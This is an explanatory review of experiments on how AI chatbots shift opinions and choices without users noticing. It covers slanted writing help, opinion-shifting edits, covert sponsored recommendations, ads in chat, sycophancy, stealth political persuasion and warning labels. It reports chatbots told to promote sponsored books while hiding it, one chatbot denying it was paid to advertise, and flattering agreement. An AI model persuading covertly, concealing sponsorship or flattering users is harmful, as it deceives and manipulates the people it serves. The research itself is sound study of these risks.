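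A user might try to check whether his opinion has changed by comparing it with the one he remembers, but his memory may have shifted too. At the end of their experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they had thought of social media before taking part. Random assignment should have given the groups similar views at the start, yet the assistant they had used affected these recollections by 0.14 SD. Some people may only have wanted to appear consistent. Others may have sincerely misremembered their earlier opinion as closer to their new one, and so would have had no change to notice.

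Comparing groups, or asking people for their views beforehand and keeping the answers, is more reliable than asking them afterward whether a chatbot influenced them. Someone who says it did not may be right, but the statement is weak evidence either way.

### When nobody chose the slant

In all of these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a heavy slant. When Jakesch and colleagues had people rate a sample of the suggestions, 86 per cent of the full sentences took the intended side. An unintended slant might also affect opinions, even in accurate answers to factual questions.

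Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this with history in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They asked 1,912 Americans to read summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to act as a historian and teacher, with no political instructions. Two further groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

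Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summaries people read | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia readers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
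| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

The default summaries, requested without any slant, moved opinions by a tenth of a point, about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. This effect is one of the smallest and the least certain. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant difference between the default summaries and Wikipedia in any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis moderately supported the absence of an effect in each group. The liberal summaries had a significant effect in all three.

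The comparison also can't establish which source is slanted, since Wikipedia has to choose a framing too. Other evidence in the article suggests that the slant comes from the model. GPT-4o tended to give liberal framings to a wide range of similar events, even when the researchers dropped the instruction to act as a historian. Systematic tests would be needed to determine whether the model leans the same way on other subjects.

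The article does not report whether readers noticed the framing. It would have been hard to notice, because an accurate summary can be slanted by which true facts it includes and emphasizes, and most people would need to know the history already to see what it had played down. The experiments that asked people whether they noticed a slant used strong, deliberate ones, while the one that tested a model's ordinary slant did not report on noticing. A milder slant is presumably harder to spot, but it probably also persuades people less. The models in both kinds of experiment are now several generations old, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for current ones.

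### Edits that change a draft

People also ask chatbots to improve what they have already written. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine LLMs changed the opinion a post expressed when they edited it. The researchers gave the models posts that people had written on contested topics and told them to improve the writing while preserving its voice and meaning. Software scored each post's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit.

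The edits shifted the posts in consistent directions. Gemma 3, a Google model, made posts more favourable to abortion, feminism and every other topic in one set except atheism, and models from other companies showed broadly similar patterns. The models produced favourable statements about atheism when the researchers asked them directly, but their edits tended to make posts less favourable to it. So a chatbot's stated opinions don't reliably predict how it edits.

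This study measured texts, not effects on people. Its claim about collective opinion comes from a mathematical model and from simulations on data from real social networks. In the model, each person repeatedly updates an opinion between 0 and 1:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t))$$

Here $x_i(0)$ is person $i$'s original opinion, and $\lambda_i$, their stubbornness, is the weight they give it. The rest of the weight goes to the posts they read from others, where $W_{ij}$ is the influence of person $j$ and $f$ is the AI's change to each post. In the simplest version, $f$ moves every post slightly towards one fixed opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare this to an invisible neighbour who influences everybody and never changes their mind.

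An invented example shows how the effect grows. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, puts a weight of 0.2 on that original opinion, and reads posts that the AI has moved a tenth of the way towards 1. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.55. But people adjust to what they read, so their next posts start from a higher point, and the AI moves those too. Opinions settle at about 0.64, a total shift nearly three times the size of the first edit. This result depends on the example's assumptions, including that readers never learn to discount edited posts.

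Another study with Oxford researchers, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), did test people. In its main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then produced a version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the writer could edit until it matched their opinion. Writers edited the AI's version only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 per cent of the time.

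Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the writers' political opinions 4.5 points more extreme and the writers 7.8 points more confident in the AI-assisted versions. Most writers said they would not want an AI to make their views look more extreme, but they had approved paragraphs that did so.

To test whether these writers were unaware of the problem, Röttger and colleagues showed warnings to some members of a new group, including one that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it, and the researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That conclusion may be premature, because the warning described what Bovens would call a type of influence, and writers still had to recognise an instance of it in a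 particular paragraph. Some may have looked for exaggeration and found none, while others may have seen it and decided that the clearer prose was worth it.

Explicitly instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration either. The researchers had more success training a system on their data to score possible outputs and select those with less distortion, but writers liked the results less.

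In a further test, readers found AI writing more persuasive when the AI distorted more. A writer who suspects that an edit has gone too far can compare it with the draft, but readers never see the draft, so they can't tell how much of an opinion is the writer's own.

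## Influence through recommendations and agreement in conversation

A shopper who asks a chatbot for advice is usually still working out what she wants, so she has no earlier choice of her own to compare the answer with.

If the woman asking which tent to buy uses a search engine, a maker can pay for a slot on the results page, typically near the top. She may not recognise it as an advertisement, but she can scroll past it or block it with software, and the other tents are still on the page. A conversation has no separate slot for advertising. One model interprets her question, chooses which tents to mention and describes them, so the paid part of the answer reads like the rest. The model can also fit the description to her, for example by calling the sponsored tent easy to carry if she has mentioned a bad back. That may be true, and a friend who knew about tents might say the same.

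### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this kind of promotion works and whether people notice it. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

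The researchers assigned people at random to one of five versions of the shop:

- *Search*: an ordinary results page with the sponsored books at the top and no label.
- *Chat with placement*: a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally.
- *Blunt persuasion*: the same chatbot with instructions to push the sponsored book hard and never to reveal that it was doing so.
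- *Labelled persuasion*: a chatbot that pushed just as hard, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
- *Subtle persuasion*: a chatbot with instructions to push the sponsored book without letting the user notice.

Each person in a chat group talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers found no significant differences between the models.

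| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of the books they then picked out that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Blunt persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

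Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the gap between 22.4 and 26.8 per cent could easily be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a much larger effect, raising the rate to nearly three times that of the search page.

Labels and a warning lowered that rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show that labels are useless, because its margin of error includes a reduction of up to 15 points. Even with the label, more than half of the shoppers chose the book the chatbot was promoting.

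Concealment reduced sales of the sponsored books. The subtle chatbot's share of sponsored choices was 20.5 points lower than the blunt one's, a drop of more than half the gain that blunt persuasion had achieved over placement alone. An operator that wants to avoid suspicion may therefore have to accept a weaker effect. It would still sell many more sponsored books than an operator that only rearranged the list, and better instructions might reduce the loss.

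### Failing to notice at all

After choosing a book, participants answered the question of whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the favoured books from all the ones they had seen. The detection score in the table is the average share of a person's picks that really were sponsored, with a zero for everyone who reported no bias. For blunt persuasion, it works out as follows:

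$$0.223 \times 0.801 \approx 0.179$$

(The other three chat rows don't multiply out exactly, because the researchers averaged over the five models.) The score is low mainly because nearly 78 per cent of the group reported no bias. Even if everyone who reported bias had picked out the books perfectly, the score would have risen only from 17.9 to 22.3 per cent. People who suspected the blunt chatbot generally knew which books it was promoting, though the score doesn't count the sponsored books they missed against them.

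People were no better at detecting promotion on the search page than in the chat with placement, so an unlabelled advertisement can also go unnoticed in a list of results. They noticed blunt persuasion more often than either. But the search page hardly affected people's choices, whereas the blunt chatbot changed many people's choices and most of them still reported no bias.

### Talking down the alternatives

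To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues listed eleven tactics and had three other AI models check every book description for them. In the blunt version, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others, and claims that a book suited the particular reader were 65 points more common. Outright falsehoods, such as an invented award, were rare.

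The chatbots also presented unsponsored books less favorably. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for these books than for sponsored ones, and flat, minimal descriptions were 42 points more common. Conversations in which the chatbot relied heavily on these two tactics were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics, and a hesitant shopper might have prompted more caveats. The effect of praise is hard to judge because almost every sponsored book received some, which left the researchers little to compare it with.

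If talking down the alternatives works, it could help explain why so few people noticed. Gushing praise may remind a shopper of a sales pitch, but a dull description of another book just makes that book seem dull. She would have to read the catalogue entry to see what the chatbot had left out. Similarly, every sentence in the historical summaries used in Shu and colleagues' experiment was accurate, and the slant came from the choice of facts.

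The subtle chatbots used nearly every persuasive technique less. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books in the blunt version, but only 29 words longer in the subtle version, partly because its instructions asked for similar lengths. The gap between sponsored and other books in how often they were described flatly shrank from 42 points to 8. Statistically, such differences account for most of the 20-point drop in persuasion that came with concealment, which suggests that the chatbots became harder to notice largely by doing less to persuade.

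### Learning the truth afterwards

Participants could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers take this lack of difference as a sign of real conviction, since people who had only given in to pressure would presumably have preferred the money. But it could equally mean the persuaded shoppers cared as little about their books as everyone else. Most people in every group took the dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40.

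The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3 points in the chat with placement, and by a statistically insignificant 1 point in the search group. Salvi and colleagues call these effects modest, but most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the blunt persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book now gave it up, or about one in six.

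The group with labels reacted to the debriefing as strongly as the others. The researchers suggest that people had registered the labels without seeing the chatbot's arguments as persuasion, so the debriefing still told them something new. It may also have annoyed them by presenting the whole study as a test of manipulation. Most people who had kept their book still kept it after the debriefing, perhaps because they had decided that they liked it however they had come to choose it. That is reasonable for a novel, but it would be less reassuring if the choice were a financial one, such as a pension fund.

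### Advertisements in a cover letter

People in that experiment knew they were shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, an early version of *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied advertisements in conversations about other things. They asked 179 Americans to use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals, writing a story or drafting a cover letter. For some of them, the chatbot worked a product into its answers whenever it could find a connection, choosing products partly by guessing the user's interests from the conversation. Some of these people also saw a small "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained an advertisement.

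About half of the people who had the link did not notice it, and only a handful clicked on it. Between 67 and 88 per cent of people shown advertisements, depending on the group, noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw the training sites Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed that the chatbot had named them because they were popular. Another said it felt as if the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". Some mistook the product links for references. People using GPT-4o, the better of the two models in the study, rated its answers as more credible with unlabelled advertisements than without any, but this comparison is tentative because each group had only about 30 people.

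These users noticed the influence but were wrong about who was behind it. The mistake is easy to make because chatbots also mention well-known brands without anyone paying for it. Even a careful reader can't tell a paid mention from an unpaid one if the wording is the same.

A user can ask a chatbot whether it is advertising, but the answer comes from the same model that is doing the advertising. Roughly 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the advertising or asked it to stop, far more than clicked on the link. When one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it answered no. Salvi and colleagues' blunt and subtle chatbots were likewise instructed never to disclose the sponsorship, so asking them would probably not have helped.

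In one case, a teacher's cover letter came back with an advertisement in it, a sentence about making classroom materials in Canva, a design program. The teacher objected to it in the survey. If the sentence had stayed in, the employer would have read it as the applicant's own enthusiasm.

### Agreement

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is the usual name for a chatbot's tendency to go along with users' views or to praise them more than they deserve. It is hard to notice because it reinforces what people already think. Suppose the man with the chatbot remarks that he is starting to like the tax on second homes, and the chatbot tells him that this is a thoughtful position. He may end the conversation surer of his opinion, but he has no new opinion to be suspicious of.

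Myra Cheng and others found that sycophantic answers can entrench people's convictions and make them less willing to take responsibility (*Science*, March 2026, cited in Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, *The AI's Poker Face*, 2026). Flattery can be conspicuous, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 and described as "noticeably more sycophantic", but people may mistake milder flattery for politeness.

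Frantzi and colleagues tried to separate what a chatbot argues from how agreeably it argues. They had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They told the chatbot to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough with one group and that it has gone too far with another, as long as the position was tenable, but did not tell it to persuade either group. With a third group, the chatbot had no assigned position, and a fourth group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. All 616 participants rated their opinion from 0 to 10 before and after.

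Compared with the people who only recorded their views, those whose chatbot took the position that feminism has not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that position, and those whose chatbot took the opposite position moved 0.38 points towards it. The chatbot with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which is another sign that GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, leaned liberal without being instructed to. The study covers one topic, though, and some people may have felt more comfortable giving a pro-feminist answer after talking about the subject.

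Another AI model judged whether each conversation was sycophantic, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of human readers. The model counted a chatbot as sycophantic if the chatbot reinforced the user's opinion or softened its own objections until they hardly challenged the user. By this standard, 98 per cent of the conversations without an assigned position were sycophantic, as were 87 per cent of those with one, so a chatbot could be sycophantic even while disagreeing with the user.

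People in sycophantic conversations felt that the chatbot shared their views more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive. But their opinions did not change measurably more, and the researchers found no sign that sycophancy strengthened the views people started with. They conclude that argument changes opinions, while sycophancy makes the conversation feel good.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. The study did not assign flattery at random, and fewer than one in ten conversations had none, which left few for comparison. The margin of error on flattery's effect is about half a point in either direction. That is larger than the whole effect of the chatbot with no assigned position, so the study could have missed a flattery effect of that size.

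Ratings of the chatbots' persuasiveness did not differ significantly between the groups, although the groups' opinions had moved by quite different amounts. The ratings were related to how agreeable a chatbot was, and were a poor guide to how far people's opinions had moved. When the chatbot argued that feminism has gone too far, it responded to the reasons of 92 per cent of the users who agreed with it but only 24 per cent of those who disagreed. With the rest it tended to change the subject or soften its language. A user could feel that the chatbot had listened without realising that it had never answered their point.

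The article doesn't report whether users noticed a lean, so we don't know whether they thought the agreeable chatbot was impartial. People can feel that a chatbot shares their views without thinking it neutral, but that feeling gives them little reason to suspect it. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people whose views the writing assistant supported were much less likely to notice its imbalance than people whose views it opposed.

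### How far to trust reports of noticing

Any figure for how many people noticed depends on how the researchers asked. If they ask whether you noticed any bias, you learn that there may have been some, and you might then remember a recommendation that seemed pushy and answer yes, though you thought nothing of it at the time. Tang and colleagues saw something similar. They asked people to rate the chatbot before mentioning advertising, and most of the criticism of the advertisements came only after the questions turned to products and brands.

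Some people also report bias where there is hardly any. In the book experiment, about 11 per cent did so in the two groups where the only promotion was the order of the list. They were partly right, since sponsored books did come first. But only 24 per cent of the books that the search group picked out were sponsored, compared with 20 per cent expected from random picks, so most of these people were probably guessing. The chat with placement group did somewhat better, at 38 per cent.

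A rough correction is possible. Suppose that a share $n$ of a group really notices the persuasion, and that everyone else says yes at the false-alarm rate $f$. The share who say yes is then

$$r = n + (1-n)f, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{r-f}{1-f}$$

If the false-alarm rate is the 10.7 per cent from the chat with placement, about 13 per cent of the blunt persuasion group, 4 per cent of the subtle group and 33 per cent of the labelled group really noticed. A second estimate, based on the books people picked out, gives about 17, 9 and 34 per cent, assuming that those who really noticed always picked correctly and that guessers were right a fifth of the time. Both methods simplify, but by either one the raw answers overstate how many people noticed what the chatbot was doing.

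The answer "no" is also hard to interpret. In the labelled group, 60 per cent said that they had noticed no bias, although they had read a warning and been shown the labels. Some must have missed the labels. Others may have seen them but not considered a labelled advertisement a bias, just as Tang and colleagues' participants saw the brands without thinking of them as advertising. It would be clearer to ask separately whether people saw any promotion, whose they thought it was and whether it had affected them.

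Researchers can avoid prompting participants by looking at what they do before anyone asks. The participants who complained to Tang and colleagues' chatbot about its advertisements had clearly noticed them unaided. Counting complaints misses everyone who noticed and kept quiet, so it gives a minimum, whereas a leading question may give too high a figure. Neither method reproduces ordinary use, in which nobody asks people what they noticed, and they have more chances to become suspicious because they use a chatbot for much longer than a single session.

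A challenge can begin even if few people notice the persuasion. If only 4 per cent of shoppers saw through the subtle chatbot, a shop with 100,000 customers would still have 4,000 people who might object. But each would have only a suspicion based on one conversation, and so would many customers of a shop with little to hide. In the book experiment, 14.6 per cent of people reported bias when the chatbot was covertly pushing books, and 10.7 per cent did when it only listed them first. An operator could therefore dismiss any single complaint as the customer's imagination, often correctly.

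## How large unnoticed influence is over weeks of ordinary use

Researchers asked the people in these experiments to write about a political question, choose a book or argue about feminism. In ordinary use, the subject may never come up. Someone could ask a chatbot for recipes, spreadsheet formulas and help with awkward emails for two months without discussing a particular tax, so any bias the chatbot had about that tax would not affect them.

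*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment closer to these conditions. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against each user's existing view of an economic policy, but only when the topic arose naturally. The second and third used an unmodified chatbot, and the third group afterwards had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

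Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single overt conversation. On a two-option question about the policy, stealth persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation shifted them by 21.

An estimate as small as 0.034 SD could easily be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size, at about 1,053 people each, the standard error of the difference between two of them would be roughly

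$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1053}+\tfrac{1}{1053}} \approx 0.044 \text{ SD}$$

That gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.05 to 0.12 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would narrow it, perhaps to between −0.02 and 0.09 if those attitudes predict later ones well. Both ranges include zero, and both lie far below 0.36. So the experiment is good evidence that stealth persuasion had much less effect than an open conversation, but it isn't precise enough to show whether stealth persuasion had no effect or moved three people in a hundred.

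The word "stealth" refers to how Kalla designed the chatbot to work, not to how many participants noticed the persuasion. In the shorter experiments, a minority usually noticed. Anyone who noticed in this study may have discounted the arguments, which would have lowered the average effect.

### What one open conversation can do

The strong effect of the overt conversation fits earlier research. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 LLMs, which in most cases had been told to change the person's mind on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less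 than a point. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still kept 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift.

In similar experiments around elections, about one American in 25 changed their stated voting intention after talking to a chatbot that promoted a candidate, compared with roughly one person in ten in Canada and Poland (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that talking to the models about politics persuaded people more effectively than standard campaign advertisements did.

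*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and were paid to research the issues in advance. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

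The AI seems to have beaten the debaters by saying more. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive they were. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

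Most of the effect disappeared with time. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This follow-up was not preregistered, but a shift of nearly two points months after one 14-minute conversation is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. In a separate test, the AI had raised much more money for a children's charity than canvassers had, but four and a half months later it made no detectable difference to a new decision about giving.

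### Why stealth persuasion did so little

Kalla's stealth chatbot differed from the overt conversation in timing as well as secrecy. It could only influence users when the topic came up, and any effect it had in the early weeks had time to fade. The overt conversation came at the end, so its effect had little time to fade if the final survey followed soon after.

The meaning of this result depends on how often the topic came up. If the policy came up for only one user in ten, an average effect of 0.034 SD over the whole group would mean an effect of 0.34 SD among the people who discussed it, nearly as large as that of the overt conversation. If it came up for everybody, the stealth arguments had almost no effect. A chatbot that people consult mainly about politics would be a serious worry in the first case but a minor one in the second.

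Any one economic policy probably comes up rarely in ordinary chatbot use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 84 per cent of 625 active ChatGPT users named productivity as their most frequent use. They also cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, looking for information and writing together made up about 77 per cent. Some of those requests for information must have been political, so these figures don't give a rate for any single policy.

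Experiments that combined a hidden slant with guaranteed exposure help separate the two explanations. The slanted writing assistants in Jakesch and colleagues' study moved opinions by about 0.2 SD in one sitting, more than half the effect of Kalla's overt conversation and about six times that of his stealth chatbot. The comparison is rough because the topics and models differed, but if secrecy were the main obstacle, the assistants should have had a much smaller effect.

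Hiding the attempt to persuade probably still makes a chatbot less persuasive. If it answers a question about mortgage rates with 37 claims about economic policy, the user will notice, so it has to leave most of its arguments out. The shopping chatbots that tried to avoid notice similarly lost more than half of their persuasive gain.

Whether people know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them seems to matter less than what it can say. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, found that these beliefs fell by 9.1 points even among people told that the AI would try to persuade them. The warning had no detectable effect, though the data don't rule out a moderate one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), however, reports that disclosing the intent to persuade does reduce persuasion. If so, secrecy should have helped Kalla's stealth chatbot, which makes low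 exposure an even likelier reason for its weak result.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into a persuasive conversation. That is a good reason not to treat a ten-point shift in a paid study as a forecast, but it is less reassuring if an operator makes its chatbot raise the subject itself. Users of such a chatbot would be exposed to more persuasion than Kalla's were, though they would also have more reason to become suspicious.

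### The dispute over real-world effects

Others have reached similar conclusions by looking outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now use a better persuader than any human, we should see it working, and we don't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks it is easier to persuade someone who is already listening than to get people's attention or shift a view they already hold.

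The cost of reaching people supports Simon's argument. Chen, Kalla and Le (2025) count both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. On their estimates, as Simon reports them, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but persuading a voter would still cost far more than running the chatbot.

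Few of the texts that campaigns send with AI lead to conversations. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political says the firm sent more than 3 million messages and got more than 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 messages. If one in 25 of those voters changed their voting intention, as in the American election experiment, the firm would have changed the intentions of about 1,400 people. If a third of the effect lasted a month, fewer than 500 of them would still hold their new intention by then.

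AI also had no obvious effect on the American midterm elections of November 2026. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* describes close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly from Republicans, backed by more than $187 million. The Democrats still won, as many polls had predicted. Foreign influence campaigns struggled to reach real readers, although one expert warned that some campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

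This evidence counts heavily against the idea that AI is already moving whole electorates by ten points. It is much less informative about a one-point shift, which would be undetectable among the other things that affect an election. Advertisers and foreign agents also have to find an audience, while a popular chatbot already has one, so Simon's bottleneck applies only partly to its operator. Kalla's experiment is the better evidence here, because his stealth chatbot had users from the start. Those users seem to have given the policy little attention.

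### One point among 30 million people

Suppose that 30 million people use chatbots that all lean slightly towards the tax on second homes, and that after eight weeks support among them is one percentage point higher than it would otherwise have been. That is 300,000 more supporters. If they all voted in a referendum, each would move a vote from one side to the other, so the margin would change by 600,000, which could decide a close referendum.

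None of the 300,000 could detect the change in themselves, and even a researcher with every conversation on file couldn't say who they were.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Every row starts from the same one-point shift.

| Assumption | Net change in supporters |
|---|---|
| All the chatbots lean towards the tax | 300,000 |
| The same, but the shift occurs only among the half of users who began as opponents | 150,000 |
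| 60 per cent of users have a chatbot that leans towards the tax, and 40 per cent have one that leans against it | 60,000 |
| Users divide evenly between the two leans | 0 |
| All lean towards the tax, everyone stops using them, and 36 to 42 per cent of the shift is left after a month | 108,000 to 126,000 |
| The same, with 14 per cent left after ten months | 42,000 |

The 150,000 figure depends on the design of Kalla's experiment. His chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, so everyone in the stealth group had a view it could reverse. A chatbot that always leans towards the tax will often be talking to people who already support it. It may make them surer, but that doesn't increase the number of supporters.

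The rows on fading assume that people stop using the chatbot, which most won't. If each eight weeks of use adds a shift $d$, and a share $r$ of the earlier shift survives the next eight weeks, the total approaches

$$\frac{d}{1-r}$$

With $d$ at one point and $r$ at 0.2, the shift levels off at 1.25 points, or 375,000 people. With $r$ at 0.8, it reaches 5 points, or 1.5 million. The effect of an open conversation fell by around 60 per cent in the first month, which suggests that $r$ is low, though the part that lasts for ten months would keep adding up. But slow influence from many answers may fade differently from the influence of a single conversation, and a chatbot may run out of arguments that its users haven't heard. Eight weeks is too short to tell. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

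The starting figure is also uncertain. The range estimated above for Kalla's experiment runs from no effect to more than three points, which among 30 million people means between zero and about a million. An operator could cite the low end and a critic the high end without misreading the data.

Two chatbots with opposite leans can change many people's opinions without changing the overall result. If users divide evenly between them, 150,000 people come to support the tax and 150,000 come to oppose it. A referendum would give the same result as before, but 300,000 people would hold an opinion they would not otherwise have held. Each group has the same complaint it would have had if the other chatbot didn't exist, so these changes matter to anyone who thinks people should be able to challenge what influences them, though someone who cares only about election results can ignore them.

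A single chatbot may also lean in different directions for different people. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a Princeton study in which 167 people asked ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts, first with its memory of them on and then with it off. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.08 SD. The result is preliminary and could be due to chance, and it measures the slant of the answers, not any change in opinion. If the lean is real, it would largely cancel out across a closely divided state, but Democrats and Republicans there would read slightly different accounts of the same candidates.

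## Disclosure by labels and warnings

One response to an influence that people can't see is to tell them about it before, during or after the exchange. Disclosure can draw people's attention to the influence, weaken it, and give them something to object to.

A disclosure can help people notice persuasion, resist it or contest it, and it can succeed at any one of these while failing at the others. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to recommend a tent and sees the word "Sponsored" beside the first one on its list. She notices the promotion but likes the description and buys the tent anyway, so the label hasn't weakened the influence. Now suppose there is no label, but she read that morning that companies can set up chatbots to persuade. She distrusts the warm description and picks another tent. The influence has failed, but she doesn't know that anyone paid for the recommendation, so she has nothing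 definite to complain about. Or the operator might list its paying partners on a web page that hardly any customers read. Sales of the sponsored tent would stay the same, but a journalist who found the page could object on the customers' behalf.

Most experiments measure only whether disclosure weakens an influence, which matters for protecting people but matters less for whether anyone can challenge it.

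### A warning before a political conversation

The best evidence that a warning can weaken an AI's influence comes from two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports both experiments and has not yet been peer reviewed. Participants rated an opinion, talked to an LLM instructed to change it, and rated it again.

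Before the conversation, some participants read a short general warning that LLMs can sound confident although their answers aren't always accurate or balanced. According to the warning, LLMs sometimes make honest mistakes, but they can also have motives beyond giving accurate information, because someone can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate. They may therefore select or slant information, "emphasizing one side of an issue".

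In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was the average of five answers, including which of two charities should receive $100. The warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.89.

In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift in opinion by 3.23 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A third group read the same warning and also learned whether the AI had instructions to make them agree or disagree. The reduction in this group was 3.50 points.

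Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1 per cent, with an interval from 36.8 to 59.5. The pooled reduction in points was 2.06, which is only about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people who saw no warning moved on average. The two figures can differ because the AI moved people much further on some topics than on others, and each method of pooling weights the topics differently. The warnings clearly helped, but the estimate of how much depends on the method used.

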